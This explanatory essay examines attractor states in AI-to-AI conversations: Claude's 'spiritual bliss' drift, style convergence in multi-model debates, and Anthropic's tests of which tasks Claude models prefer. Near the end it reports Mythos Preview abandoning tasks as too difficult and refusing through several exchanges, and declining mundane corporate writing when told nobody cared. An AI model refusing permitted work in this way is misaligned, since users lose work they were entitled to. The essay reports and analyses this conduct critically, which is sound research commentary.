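The best-known explanation comes from Scott Alexander's June 2025 Astral Codex Ten blog post, *The Claude Bliss Attractor*. He first describes what happened when people asked ChatGPT to reproduce a picture and repeatedly fed the result back in. After many rounds, the people in the picture turned into grotesque caricatures of Black people. Alexander suspects that ChatGPT has a bias toward adding diversity that is too small to notice in one picture but accumulates because each new picture starts from the last one.

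Alexander thinks Claude has a similarly slight bias toward talk of consciousness and bliss. Training pushed it to be friendly, compassionate, open-minded and curious, and in human writing the character who best fits that description is "kind of a hippie". He writes that you would never notice this in ordinary use, because if you ask about flatworm genetics, you get an answer about flatworm genetics. But when two copies have only each other's messages to respond to, the hippie tendencies build up.

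Alexander doesn't give a formula, but a simple one captures the idea. Let $x_t$ measure how spiritual message number *t* is, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose each reply keeps some multiple *a* of the previous message's tone and adds a small push *b*:

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + b$$

Two conversations that start at zero with the same bias, a push of $b = 0.01$ per message, can end very differently. If *a* is 0.9, each reply loses a tenth of the previous message's tone, and the conversation levels off at $b/(1-a)$, or 0.1, which hardly anyone would call spiritual. If *a* is 1.05, each reply slightly exaggerates the previous one, and the conversation hits the maximum at about the 37th message.

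This may help explain why the bliss ending disappeared. A developer could remove it without changing the bias by making the model less inclined to echo and amplify whoever it is talking to. If that happened to Opus 4.5, its monologues might have stayed spiritual because a model continuing its own text has no other speaker to resist. This is a guess, and Korpman's figures fit other explanations too. The formula also suggests that work protects against drift because new input, such as an engineer's error messages about a database, keeps bringing the conversation back to the task.

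Bowman finds Alexander's account "about right". In his version, models learn during training to take conversations in a warmer, more curious and more open-hearted direction, and fifty rounds of this produce mantras and spiral emoji. Fish is less satisfied. He isn't surprised that two copies of a model go to some extreme, but he wouldn't have guessed they would so often go to this one. He suggests that Claude may have many such tendencies and that this one is slightly stronger than the rest. That could be true, but it doesn't explain why this one is stronger.

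If Alexander is right, conversations between models with other habits should drift toward other end states, and some do. In *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, two copies of GPT-5.2 told to talk about anything ended up revising a document called a "Growth Contract", each asking for details that neither could supply. A reader who tried this with GPT-4o got pages of advice on stakeholder engagement. Settling of some kind seems to be common. Ko and Geiping, whose work Lopez-Sola and colleagues build on, found that self-play conversations settle into end states that differ by model.

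The results from Lopez-Sola and colleagues are harder for the hippie theory to explain, because Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen also reached bliss without Anthropic's character training. Perhaps every company trains its assistant to be warm and curious, and those traits lead to bliss. It's also possible that newer models learned the pattern from accounts of Claude. Bowman says that descriptions of Claude's undesirable behaviour can help cause it, and Anthropic had already seen Claude pick up odd habits from published transcripts of an earlier experiment. By 2026, models could train on plenty of writing about Claude and spiritual bliss.

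Lopez-Sola and colleagues conclude instead that the state comes from the dynamics of dialogue and not from a particular model or prompt. This seems too strong, because three of their seven models mostly did not enter that state. Dialogue may drive a conversation to an extreme, but which extreme it reaches still depends a lot on the model.

### Why it ends in silence

Clara Collier, one of the interviewers in *Claude Finds God*, objected to the feedback theory. If each copy exaggerates what the other has just said, the conversation should get more and more manic. Instead it calms down, sometimes ending in many blank turns followed by a single candle emoji. Fish agreed that this was puzzling. If feedback simply strengthened the talk about consciousness, he would expect ever deeper philosophy, but the conversations go through distinct phases.

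A forum post called *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* suggests that simplicity, self-reference, confidence, and resistance to contradiction could increase with every turn, rather than spirituality itself. "Everything is one" has most of these properties. It's short, it sounds certain, and it leaves the other speaker nothing to argue with. Silence is simpler and even harder to contradict, so on this view it is a natural endpoint.

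Another post, *the bliss attractor as entropy minimum*, turns a related idea into a prediction. It concerns *entropy*, a measure of how uncertain the next token is. If the possible tokens have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots$, then

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The post predicts that the entropy of token choices falls steadily during the conversation and that the messages end up clustered in a map of meanings. A choice among eight equally likely tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. If one token has a 99% chance and another has 1%, the entropy is about 0.08 bits.

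There is some support for the clustering. Lopez-Sola and colleagues converted every message to a point in such a map and found that each model's conversations tended to finish in the same region. But almost any theory predicts this, and almost any conversation that gets stuck will become more predictable. Two copies of a model swapping thumbs-up emoji would have very low entropy and no spiritual content. It would be more useful to know whether the text became predictable before it became spiritual, which would support the theory, or afterward, which would suggest that the spiritual theme made the text more predictable.

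### An assistant with nobody to assist

Feedback also doesn't easily explain how the conversation begins. Opus 4 often asked about consciousness in its very first message, before there was anything to amplify. A better explanation is that post-training produces a character whose purpose is to help someone. Without a user or a task, that character is still polite, curious, appreciative and keen to ask questions. When two such characters meet knowing only that they are both AIs, the obvious topic is their own nature.

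If this explanation is right, the pattern should weaken when there is a task and change when developers change the character. Anthropic's findings fit both predictions. The explanation also fits an observation in the Mythos Preview card that some pairs began by inventing a small project or question to pursue, but lost that structure within a few turns and then tried to leave or drifted into repetition. Anthropic describes this as a lack of direction without an outside goal.

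If the explanation is right, the pattern should also be missing, or very different, before post-training. The evidence on this is thin and doesn't involve Claude. In the comments on *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, the post's author reports that early in post-training, long conversations between copies of OLMo looked much like the output of its base model, with endless repeated tokens, and that they became more coherent as training went on. The author draws almost the opposite conclusion, guessing that a long, strange conversation weakens the effects of the assistant's training until the model behaves like its base model again.

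That guess works better for the models that break down into repetition than for Opus 4, whose conversations stayed affectionate and orderly almost to the end. Claude's behavior is hard to explain further because, as Bowman points out, successive Claude models differ in their training text, their later training and the weight given to each part of it, so comparing them is far from a controlled experiment. Anthropic says it did not intentionally train for the bliss state, but the state could still be an unintended result of training.

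### Does Claude want to get there?

The most discussed idea is that Claude steers toward bliss because it prefers that state. When Anthropic showed Opus 4 the transcripts and asked it to interpret them, Opus 4 expressed wonder and said that, if any experience was present, these were joyous states that might be a form of wellbeing. It also said the conversations should continue. A commenter on *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* took this response as close to proof.

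The post's author disagreed, and I think correctly. Calling a state joyous is different from steering a conversation toward it, and Claude would probably say similar things about many happy conversations that it never starts. The author also pointed to tests where Claude chooses between tasks. One of Opus 4's favourites was writing a guide to building a cheap water filter for disaster areas, yet the copies never discussed water filters, as they might have if they were following their preferences. This objection is fair but not decisive, because another favourite was writing a short poem about a complex philosophical concept, which is much closer to what the copies produced.

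Conversations that Claude could leave are better evidence. If Claude were steering toward bliss, we would expect it to stay until it got there, but it usually left after about seven turns. Fish suggests, as one possibility among several, that the models may not want to reach bliss and do so only because the conversation has to continue. A more ordinary possibility is that assistants learn to wrap up politely once a discussion is complete, in which case neither leaving early nor staying would show whether they want to reach bliss.

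A reader of *models have some pretty funny attractor states* compared these conversations to eating a whole bowl of potato chips. Another chip is always the easiest thing to reach for, even if you are full and would rather stop. Conversations could likewise reach bliss through a series of small local choices, even if the models have no preference for bliss itself. One could test this by stopping the copies at turn 15 and letting them choose between continuing and starting something new. A model that preferred bliss should choose to continue more often as the conversation got closer to it.

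### How much is the prompt?

The researchers may have caused all this through the wording of their prompt. Telling an AI that it has complete freedom and is talking to another AI sounds like the start of a science fiction story, and models have trained on many stories about machines that become conscious. If the wording is the cause, changing it should change how the conversations end.

Fish had seen such conversations online and assumed they took a good deal of steering, but he changed his mind when his own deliberately minimal prompts gave the same result. Bowman's experience also suggests that steering isn't the cause. He tried to reproduce another popular kind of AI conversation, which mixed prophecies about the end of the world with the look of an old computer terminal. He got almost none, even with prompts written to encourage it, while bliss kept appearing in tests where he wasn't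 looking for it. The audits are further evidence, since Claude still drifted toward bliss 13% of the time when it was given a role instead of freedom.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues came closest to separating the effect of the prompt from the effect of the conversation. They gave models questionnaires about their view of the world, such as whether nature is conscious, sometimes after the open-ended prompt alone and sometimes after a whole conversation. The conversation changed more answers than the prompt did. The questionnaires measured stated beliefs rather than bliss, but the result suggests that the conversation has some effect beyond that of the prompt.

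The prompt still clearly matters for the newer models. Opus 4.5 goes from 5% to 98% when the setting changes, and Opus 4.8 responds to a menu of topics. Bowman also says that a prompt steering the copies toward something else will prevent the bliss ending. Bliss was therefore the default ending for Opus 4's conversations. It seems to be one of several possible endings for its successors, and the setting has much more influence on which one they reach.

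### When a request follows

Lopez-Sola and colleagues tested roughly what happens when a user makes a request at the end of one of these conversations. They placed a finished self-play conversation before each new request, as though the model had just taken part in it. They used 300 harmful requests and, for most models, 250 harmless ones that only sounded dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process.

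Models that had often given unsafe answers to the harmful requests gave safe ones more often after a conversation, and the improvement was larger when the conversation had reached bliss. But this comparison is largely between different models, so the larger improvement shouldn't be credited to bliss. The conversations that reached bliss came mostly from Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek, and the others came mostly from GPT-4.1 nano and Grok. DeepSeek also gave unsafe answers less often after a conversation about arithmetic.

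Conversations that ended in bliss did not make models more likely to refuse harmless requests. Grok refused about six times as many as before, but it did so whether or not it had reached bliss. This is mildly reassuring about the effect on ordinary work, but the scoring recorded only whether a model complied or refused. An answer that explained how to stop a Python process and then added spiritual language would have counted as a success.

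## Debates in which one model's style draws in another

Models in a debate have a subject to stick to and usually a side to argue, so drifting means failing at the task, unlike when two copies of Claude are free to talk about anything. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had seven models discuss 20 controversial topics, from the death penalty to zoos and Pokémon GO. Each model debated a copy of itself, and most also debated several of the others.

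The prompt placed both models in an online forum and asked for "thoughtful, insightful, and well-reasoned opinions". In the main version, it assigned them opposing beliefs, such as support for and opposition to tuition-free college. The conversations ran for about 20 turns. The prompt did not ask the models to reach agreement or to hold their positions to the end.

### Following a conversation on a map

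Like Lopez-Sola and colleagues, Ko and Geiping represented each message as a point in a space of meanings, so that a conversation forms a path. Their version of the space had 384 dimensions. They adjusted the points for topic so that two debates about zoos would not look alike just because both mention zoos, then compared where the paths ended.

The endings clearly depend on the model. If they didn't, Grok's average ending would match Gemini's, apart from chance. In this part of the study, which added Claude Opus as an eighth model, a model's endings on different topics had an average variance of 0.287. Averaging over 20 topics divides this by 20, so chance alone would produce a variance of about 0.014 between the models' averages. The actual variance was 0.295, about twenty times as large.

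An attractor should also bring together conversations that start far apart. Between the first turn and the last, the variance across topics fell by 40% for Gemini Flash, 37% for GPT-4o mini and 13% for Qwen 3.5, but it rose for the other five models and more than doubled for Claude Opus. Most of the models drifted into a recognisable region of the map without converging on one ending. Ko and Geiping describe these regions as broad and say that the endings still depend on the topic, so their abstract's phrase "specific to each model rather than to the topic" is a little too strong.

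One of their checks could not have failed. For each model, they took the average squared distance between its endings and those of its nearest rival, then divided by the model's own variance, *W*. They treated any result above 1 as a sign that the two were separate, and all eight models passed. But the ratio simplifies to

$$1 + \frac{D}{W}$$

where *D* is the average squared distance from the rival's endings to the centre of the model's own. *D* can't be negative, so the ratio can't fall below 1 whatever the data. Two batches of endings from the same model would score about 2, which is more than Grok (1.55) or Nemotron (1.50) scored. The comparison of averages is much better evidence.

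On a scale from −1 to 1, the endings scored 0.07 for clustering by model and −0.03 for clustering by topic. Both scores are close to zero, and the comparison is biased against topic because the adjustment had already removed much of what debates on the same topic share.

### Which models moved

For mixed pairs, Ko and Geiping asked how far each model moved from its usual ending toward its partner's. Let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be the points where models A and B end up on some topic when each debates a copy of itself, and let $m_A$ be where A ends up when it debates B. The pull on A is

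$$\alpha = \frac{(m_A - s_A)\cdot(s_B - s_A)}{\lVert s_B - s_A\rVert^2}$$

A model's pull is 0 if it made no progress toward its opponent's usual ending and 1 if it went the whole way. When GPT-4.1 nano debated GPT-4o mini, nano's average pull was 0.67 and mini's was 0.30. Along the line between their usual endings, the two nearly met, at a point much closer to mini's. The total distance between them shrank by only 68%, because both also moved off that line.

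The table shows each model's average pull and how much its partners' commentary and flattery changed from when those partners debated themselves. Commentary is the share of a message that discusses the conversation itself, and flattery is a score from 0 to 1 for praising the other speaker or the exchange.

| Model | Pull toward partners | Change in partners' commentary | Change in partners' flattery |
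|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 0.27 | +0.151 | −0.040 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.36 | +0.003 | +0.097 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.44 | −0.002 | +0.080 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.52 | +0.025 | −0.041 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.54 | +0.021 | +0.116 |
| Nemotron | 0.59 | +0.035 | −0.020 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.67 | not reported | not reported |

Claude Haiku moved least toward its partners' styles. Nemotron moved toward Haiku by 0.54 more than Haiku moved toward Nemotron, and the gaps for GPT-4o mini and Gemini were almost as large. The gap with Qwen was only 0.04, which could easily be chance, although Ko and Geiping write that Haiku dominated all its partners.

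They also call GPT-4.1 nano especially malleable. That may be right, but nano was paired only with GPT-4o mini, a model from the same company, while Haiku had five partners. One pairing isn't enough to tell whether nano would shift toward any partner's style or only toward GPT-4o mini's.

A positive pull doesn't prove influence. If Gemini's debate with itself about zoos happened to end somewhere unusual, a new debate would probably end somewhere more typical, and that shift will often count as a move toward the partner. The method of averaging matters too. Ko and Geiping compared endings topic by topic and found that mixed pairs ended 23.6% closer together than the same models' usual endings. When they averaged over topics first, the figure was 44.0%, and the model that appeared to pull harder changed in 7 of 17 comparisons. They sensibly based their conclusions on the topic-by-topic comparison,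 which is stricter. The changes in what the models wrote are also more convincing evidence than the distances between endings.

### Talking about the conversation

A language model, GPT-OSS-20B, scored each message for traits such as agreement, flattery and hedging. It also divided each message among eight argumentative moves, including rebuttal, concession and commentary on the conversation. Commentary made up about a third of what Haiku wrote when it debated itself, compared with 12% for Qwen, the next highest. Haiku's share rose from about 7% in the early turns to 48% in the last few, so the long conversation seems to have brought out the habit.

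One debate between Haiku and Gemini began with the usual arguments about banning phones in schools, such as distraction and emergency calls. Haiku then pointed out that they had stopped disagreeing and asked whether they had "actually stress-tested this consensus". Gemini called this "a critical metacognitive insight" and began to write in the same way. Gemini also agreed when Haiku later said they had fallen into a pattern in which Haiku complicated Gemini's position, Gemini incorporated the complication, and the conversation became more abstract.

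Haiku's criticism was good, and the debate would have improved if Gemini had responded by challenging the consensus. Instead, Gemini only adopted Haiku's style.

Models picked up flattery from the models they debated. In a debate about school uniforms, GPT-4o mini and Gemini thanked and praised each other until their messages contained almost nothing else. When Claude Opus debated itself about New Year's resolutions, it ended with lines like "Stillness shared", which resembles the bliss attractor even though the model had a topic to debate.

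### Style and opinion can move separately

After every turn, each model rated six statements about the topic from 1 to 5, with the whole conversation in view. Two favoured the proposal, two opposed it, and the last two measured support and opposition directly. Without assigned sides, the models settled at different levels, with Grok more supportive and Haiku below the midpoint. With assigned sides, Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended to drift toward neutral, and GPT sometimes became more supportive of a proposal it was supposed to oppose. Grok held its position, even in debates where its messages and its partner's had grown more alike on the map.

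Other experiments also find that models can change how they talk to each other without changing their opinions. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three models debate political and social questions, with instructions to be friendly, neutral or hostile. Depending on the group, models reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of friendly replies and 10% to 19% of hostile ones. Yet in at least 92% of comparisons, a model's final answer was the same as its first.

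Two different models can even move apart in opinion when they debate. In *To Manipulate or Not*, Siahkamari, Nguyen and MacNeil (2026) ran 480 debates about whether human activity is the main cause of climate change, with opinions on a scale from 0 to 6. Two copies of GPT-6 Luna ended 1.26 points closer together on average. When Luna debated Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the gap grew by 0.7 or 0.8 points, depending on which model had the assigned stance. These results cover only one topic and two models, but they are a reason not to assume that models with a shared style also share a view.

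It is unclear whether a model that abandons its assigned side is doing the task badly. The prompt told it that it "intrinsically" believed in that side, so a reversal drops the role. But someone in a discussion forum who changes their mind after hearing a good argument has done nothing wrong. The reversal might also have little to do with the partner. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave five copies of GPT-4o multiple-choice questions on which the copies had disagreed. In 37% of cases, a copy changed its answer when it reconsidered without seeing anything from the others.

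### Did the debates get worse?

Many of the models probably fell short of the standard in the prompt. Across all conversations, rebuttals fell from 16% of the content in the early turns to 6% in the last few, while the judge's average agreement score, which can run from −1 to 1, rose from 0.28 to 0.69. New evidence against the other side nearly disappeared, making up 8% of what Grok wrote by the end and about 1% or less of what Haiku, GPT-4o mini, Gemini, Nemotron and Qwen wrote. The GPT models, Gemini and Nemotron also repeated themselves heavily, which makes it hard to be insightful. Their scores on a standard measure of shared wording between one turn and the next, where 1 means identical, levelled off between 0.67 and 0.85, while Claude and Grok only reached about 0.2.

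Debating models tend to end up agreeing, so agreement alone would not show a decline. The loss of evidence and the repetition are more worrying. In *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a model opposing personas and found that the share of pairs in agreement rose along a predictable curve. They could estimate that curve from how often pairs switched between agreeing and disagreeing, without using the content of the arguments.

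But this decline was general, so it doesn't show that one model's style damaged another's work. The best evidence on that question is how the partners' messages changed when they debated Haiku. Commentary rose by 15 percentage points and concessions by 10. Rebuttals and contrary evidence each fell by only about 2 points, but elaboration, which means extending an earlier claim without opposing it, fell by 23. This made the debates worse if the models left out explanations of, for example, how a phone ban would work during an emergency, but not if they only left out more praise of responsible phone use.

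Ko and Geiping's study shows a default and a shift toward a partner's default, but it doesn't show that the shift harmed the task, which it would have to do to count as task distortion. The instruction was also loose, since commentary on a discussion can be thoughtful and well reasoned. To find out whether the shift did harm, they would have had to score the arguments. Bilgin, Sami and Licato (2026) use suitable criteria in *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates*, where a judge gives each argument 0 to 5 points on eight dimensions, including factual grounding, quality of evidence and handling of counterarguments.

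One could use scores like these to test whether Gemini argues the same side of the school phones debate less well against Haiku than against itself. The judge shouldn't know which model Gemini was debating. It should score the messages both with and without the commentary, in case it likes or dislikes that style. If Gemini's scores were lower against Haiku in both cases, that would be good evidence of distortion.

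Counting repetition can't replace scoring quality, though it would be easier. In *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?*, Lai (2026) measured how closely each new argument resembled earlier ones in the same debate. Greater resemblance was associated with lower judged quality. But when Lai told the models to add something new each time, resemblance fell by similar amounts in English and Chinese, while the gains in engagement and final quality were statistically significant only in English.

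### Teams of agents

Companies increasingly have several models work together, and these results suggest that testing each model alone is not enough. A developer who knows how Gemini writes by itself could be surprised by how it writes after twenty exchanges with Haiku. Replacing one model in a pair may change the other's output, so it makes sense to test the exact pair in conversations as long as the job requires.

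The study doesn't support much more than that. It covers pairs, not larger teams, and most of its models were small ones that newer releases have surpassed. They discussed matters of opinion, with no tools and none of the outside input that might keep working agents on task.

Debate can make models' answers worse in studies that score them. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), adding a weaker model to a debate with a stronger one sometimes produced worse answers than no debate. *Stay Focused* (2025) reports that performance declined during 7% to 89% of debates, depending on the task. Neither result isolates style as the cause, since a weak model can also mislead a strong one with a wrong answer in plain prose.

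## Which tasks Claude chooses when offered two

Conversations give only indirect evidence of what a model prefers, because the model can drift toward a subject without turning another one down. Anthropic also tests Claude's choices directly by giving it two tasks and asking it to do whichever it prefers, repeating this many thousands of times with different pairs.

### The first test

Anthropic reported an early version of this test for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The tasks varied in difficulty, topic, type of work and expected effect on the world. Some let the model choose the activity ("Do anything you like"), and others let it decline ("Do nothing"). After 75 rounds of choices, Anthropic gave every task an Elo score, with zero set at the average for the options to decline. A negative score therefore means that Opus 4 usually preferred doing nothing to doing the task.

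Harm had by far the largest effect on Opus 4's choices. Of the harmful tasks, 87.2% scored below zero, compared with 7.9% of the tasks with a positive impact. Safety, not aesthetic preference, explains that result. Opus 4 also preferred free-choice tasks to ordinary ones and slightly preferred easier tasks, but it showed no consistent preference for any topic or type of task.

Even so, four of the five highly rated tasks that Anthropic printed were creative: a time traveller's monologue, a philosophical poem, an imaginary deep-sea creature, and an art installation that lets visitors experience the senses of another animal. The fifth was the guide to a cheap water filter. Averages over the whole set are stronger evidence than five examples, though Claude could strongly like a few "creative" tasks without that showing in the average.

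### A tournament of 3,600 tasks

In April 2026, Anthropic published a much larger test of Claude Mythos Preview. A language model wrote the tasks, and Anthropic filtered them for realism, leaving 3,600. Anthropic modelled 3,170 of these on what people ask Claude for, such as coding, writing and analysis. The other 430 covered unusual cases, including harmful requests and tasks that let the model explore a subject of its choice.

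Comparing every task with every other one would take

$$\frac{3600 \times 3599}{2} = 6{,}478{,}200$$

choices. Anthropic used 50 rounds of a Swiss tournament instead, a format common in chess. Nobody goes out of a Swiss tournament after losing. In each round, every player meets one opponent with a similar record so far, so tasks that keep winning meet other winners. That makes 1,800 matches a round and 90,000 over the tournament, or about 1.4% of the possible pairs.

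Skipping the rest loses little, because lopsided matches provide little information. If a model picks a poem over a hacking request 97% of the time, another win for the poem barely changes either rating. The information in a match is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where *p* is the chance that one side wins. This is 0.25 for an even match and about 0.03 for a 97% favourite, so the even match provides more than eight times as much information.

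Fifty matches per task still leave the ratings rough. Even if every match were an even one against an opponent whose rating was already known, the standard error of a task's rating would be

$$\frac{400}{\ln 10} \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{50 \times 0.25}} \approx 49 \text{ points}$$

A task with a 49-point lead wins only 57% of the time. The tournament can easily separate broad kinds of work, but luck has some effect on which tasks make a model's top 20, the list Anthropic used to describe each model's favourites.

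Anthropic also doesn't describe a "Do nothing" baseline for this version, so a low score doesn't mean that Mythos Preview would have declined the task.

### What the choices had in common

A language model also scored every task on seven dimensions, including helpfulness, harmlessness, difficulty, urgency and agency (roughly, how much freedom the task gives the model). Anthropic found that the scores for helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty best predicted high ratings. Mythos Preview's choices had the highest correlation with difficulty of any model compared, and it was the only model with a statistically significant preference for agency.

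The difficulty scale ran from 0, for a question with a one-word answer, to 10, for research-level work. Difficulty correlated strongly with complexity (0.83) and novelty (0.76), so the test couldn't show which of the three mattered. Anthropic interprets the results to mean that the model prefers substantial tasks to trivial ones, and the data seem to support little beyond that.

Mythos Preview's top 20 tasks included inventing languages, building imaginary worlds, and describing its own inner workings. One highly rated task was to write a careful first-person account of the closest thing an AI has to a word on the tip of its tongue. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, leaned more toward debugging and mathematical proofs.

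Mythos Preview also favors tasks that help people, not only solitary ones such as inventing grammars. Four of the five top tasks that Anthropic published for it involve a person in a difficult spot. In one, a pet owner wants to understand a sick dog's blood tests before calling the vet. In another, a business owner missed a loan deadline by three days because of a hospital stay.

Anthropic found Mythos Preview's preference for inventing languages odd, so it altered the tasks and measured their appeal again. Inventing a system of music, mathematics or ecology was just as appealing to the model as inventing a language, but a language task reduced to a simple vocabulary list was much less appealing. The subject therefore seems to matter less than having something complicated and new to work out. Consistent with this, an internal feature of the model that responds to intellectual tasks with many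 parts tends to be more active on higher-rated tasks.

Anthropic adds that the model tends to pass over simple, well-defined tasks. This is probably the test's most relevant finding for ordinary use, because many of the tasks people want an assistant to do are simple and well defined.

### Preferred tasks and helpful tasks

In the main prompt, Anthropic told Mythos Preview that the choice was "entirely up to you". It reran the test with five other wordings. One was a casual paraphrase with no instruction to do the chosen task. Another described a shared queue in which other agents would finish whatever was left over. In the other three, Anthropic asked for the task that seemed most enjoyable, most engaging or most helpful.

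The model's ratings under different wordings, excluding the "helpful" one, correlated at 0.73 to 0.89. Its ratings by preference and by helpfulness correlated at only 0.48.

What does 0.48 mean for a single choice? If two sets of ratings with correlation *r* follow a joint bell-shaped distribution, the chance that they put two random tasks in the same order is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

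This gives agreement on 66% of pairs for a correlation of 0.48, 76% for 0.73 and 85% for 0.89. So in about a third of pairs, the task Mythos Preview prefers is not the one it considers more helpful. Some of that disagreement is ordinary inconsistency, since other changes in wording would reorder 15% to 24% of pairs.

Anthropic concludes that what the model wants to do diverges from what it deems most helpful. The figure supports this, and may even understate it, because the pool includes harmful tasks that presumably do badly on both counts. Suppose that one task in ten is harmful, that both sets of ratings put those tasks three standard deviations below the rest, and that the ratings otherwise have nothing to do with each other. The correlation over the whole pool would still be

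$$\frac{3^2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9}{1 + 3^2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9} \approx 0.45$$

These numbers are invented, and the real overlap among harmless tasks is probably well above zero. But the overall correlation can't show how large it is, and Anthropic doesn't give a separate figure for harmless tasks.

This is compatible with the finding that helpfulness was one of the best predictors of the model's choices, because the two results measure helpfulness differently. One uses scores that a separate judge gave to each task individually, and the other uses Mythos Preview's own choices between pairs. A correlation of 0.48 is also not small, and one of the best predictors of a choice can still leave most of the variation unexplained.

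The low correlation is fairly reassuring about task distortion. If the model's preferences overrode its instructions, its ratings would have been nearly the same whether it was asked for the most helpful task or the one it preferred. Its choices changed a lot, so the instruction clearly had an effect, although the model's preferences may still have partly influenced which tasks it chose as most helpful. Checking this would require an independent ranking of how helpful the tasks are, to see whether the model's errors favor complicated, inventive work.

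### The art installation and the water filter

Anthropic illustrates Mythos Preview's taste with its reasoning about one pair of tasks. The model chose to develop an immersive art experience about the senses of a non-human animal rather than design a low-cost water filter. It described the filter as "more useful" but the art as "genuinely captivating", and it was drawn to the creative challenge and the mix of disciplines.

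Both tasks closely resemble ones on the list of Opus 4's favourites, so the example doesn't show a distaste for practical work. It is interesting because the model named usefulness as a reason to choose the filter, then chose the other task.

According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview often dismisses practical tasks as redundant or as having an obvious solution. In one case it said that the World Health Organization and Engineers Without Borders already offer excellent resources. This argument has some merit, because another guide to water filters adds little if a good one is easy to find, whereas nobody may have planned that particular art installation. On this view, the model was estimating how much difference its work would make.

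But the argument assumes that the existing guides are good enough. A relief worker with two buckets, some sand and a torn bedsheet might need instructions for exactly those materials, which the model could write and a general guide might not cover. The argument also fits poorly with the model's description of the filter as the more useful of the two. And even a sensible explanation might not be the real reason for the choice, since a model's account of its own reasons is hard to check.

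Anthropic had told the model that it could do either task, and it did one of them, so its choice didn't harm anyone's work. It would have been task distortion if a relief agency had asked for the filter guide and the model had spent half of it on what the water would taste like to a catfish. The agency could measure the harm by giving some volunteers this guide and others a plain one, then testing the water from their filters. The tournament can't detect such distortion because it doesn't grade the work.

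The preference could matter more when a model manages its own workload. If a charity gave Mythos Preview a backlog of forty requests and told it to start with whatever it likes, the model would put the request it considers less helpful first in about a third of the pairs. This isn't task distortion either, since the charity left the order open, but the charity might be unhappy with the result. Telling the model to start with the most helpful request would probably fix much of the problem.

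### What Claude reports and what it picks

Eleos AI Research, an organisation that studies the possible welfare of AI systems, tested two unfinished versions of Mythos Preview. According to its summary in Anthropic's system card, the model's stated preferences between tasks were largely consistent, but among harmless tasks they only weakly predicted its choices. The model tended to state a preference for creative and complex tasks, but it did not choose them over concrete and simple ones.

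This conflicts with Anthropic's own test, which found that Mythos Preview's choices favour difficult and complex work. Eleos used earlier versions of the model and different evaluations, and either could explain the difference. Anthropic's scale also ranged from one-word lookups to research problems, so a dislike of the most trivial questions could produce much of its correlation, even if the model had no preference between moderately simple and moderately complex tasks.

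The weak link between reports and choices also seems at odds with Anthropic's result under the casual wording, where the model didn't have to do the task it picked but the ratings stayed close to those from the main test. Harmful tasks may again be part of the explanation. A model that both says it dislikes sabotage and avoids it will look consistent over a pool that contains many sabotage tasks, while Eleos's result covers only the harmless tasks. Choosing between two specific tasks, even without doing either, may also be closer to a real choice than answering general questions about what one likes.

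### Work that Claude does only when asked

In interviews with Eleos, Mythos Preview said it would do some kinds of work only reluctantly, such as writing in voices that require it to be "manipulative or hollow". One version brought up "corporate positivity-speak" unprompted. Eleos expected such requests to be common in real use, so it tested them in two ways.

Mythos Preview wrote cheerful corporate prose without protest when Eleos instructed it to. When Eleos instead told it that the user didn't care whether the work got done, the model declined many of these tasks but still did other mundane ones. So it seems to find most dull work acceptable even when it could easily decline, with cheerful corporate prose as an exception.

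This is closer to the question of assigned work than anything in the tournament, because it compares how the model treats the same kind of task with and without an instruction. The model showed a preference when it was free to decline, but no visible one when someone wanted the work. It is unknown whether the writing suffered. A manager who asked for an upbeat announcement about the new parking rules would get one, but it might be flatter than the model could have written.

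It's also debatable whether this preference is aesthetic. Someone could object to corporate positivity because it is ugly or because it misleads people by making bad news sound good. An easy test would be to offer the model the task of writing an announcement that is relentlessly cheerful but accurate. If the model's reluctance is mainly about honesty, it would disappear in this case.

Several people using Mythos Preview inside Anthropic reported that it gave up on a task, claiming that the task was too difficult and that it did not wish to continue, and kept refusing through several more exchanges. Anthropic's automatic monitoring of the model's apparent emotions missed these cases, but people reported them often enough that the company suspects they may not be isolated.

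However, nothing connects these refusals to taste. The model gave difficulty as its reason, and on average it prefers difficult tasks. It might like choosing hard problems and still do badly when stuck on one. To attribute the refusals to a preference, we would need to know that the model abandoned kinds of tasks it usually ranks low and kept going with equally hard tasks of a kind it ranks high.

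### Changing one thing at a time

Because difficulty, complexity and novelty overlap so much, the tournament alone can't show which of them a model responds to. In June 2026, Anthropic added a method that uses families of tasks differing in only one respect, such as difficulty. It offered each version against a fixed set of reference tasks and measured how often the version won. Suppose a vocabulary list wins 30% of the time, a list with a few grammar rules wins 45%, and a full invented language wins 60%. The win rate then rises by 15 percentage points per step, which Anthropic calls a preference slope.

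A slope can mislead when the preference peaks in the middle. If the three win rates were 40%, 60% and 40%, the slope would be zero, even though the model prefers the middle version. Difficulty had this kind of peak, as every model chose tasks more often as they got harder, but chose the hardest ones less often. Tone had a similar pattern, with the models preferring slightly warm requests to both insulting and overly flattering ones.

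Anthropic has repeated both tests on several models in 2026. Some of its newest models come in two versions, Fable with more safeguards and Mythos with fewer. Its write-ups of these tests refer to Mythos.

| Model | Preference on difficulty | Among the 20 favourite tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Easiest versions over hardest | Urgent debugging, rigorous mathematics, technical explanations |
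| Claude Mythos 5 | Hardest versions over easiest | Stories, imaginary worlds and languages; urgent mathematics; AI introspection |
| Claude Opus 5 | No clear preference between hardest and easiest | Mathematics, stories and languages with tight constraints; AI alignment |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Slight preference for harder tasks | AI introspection; urgent mathematics and statistics; urgent creative and personal help |

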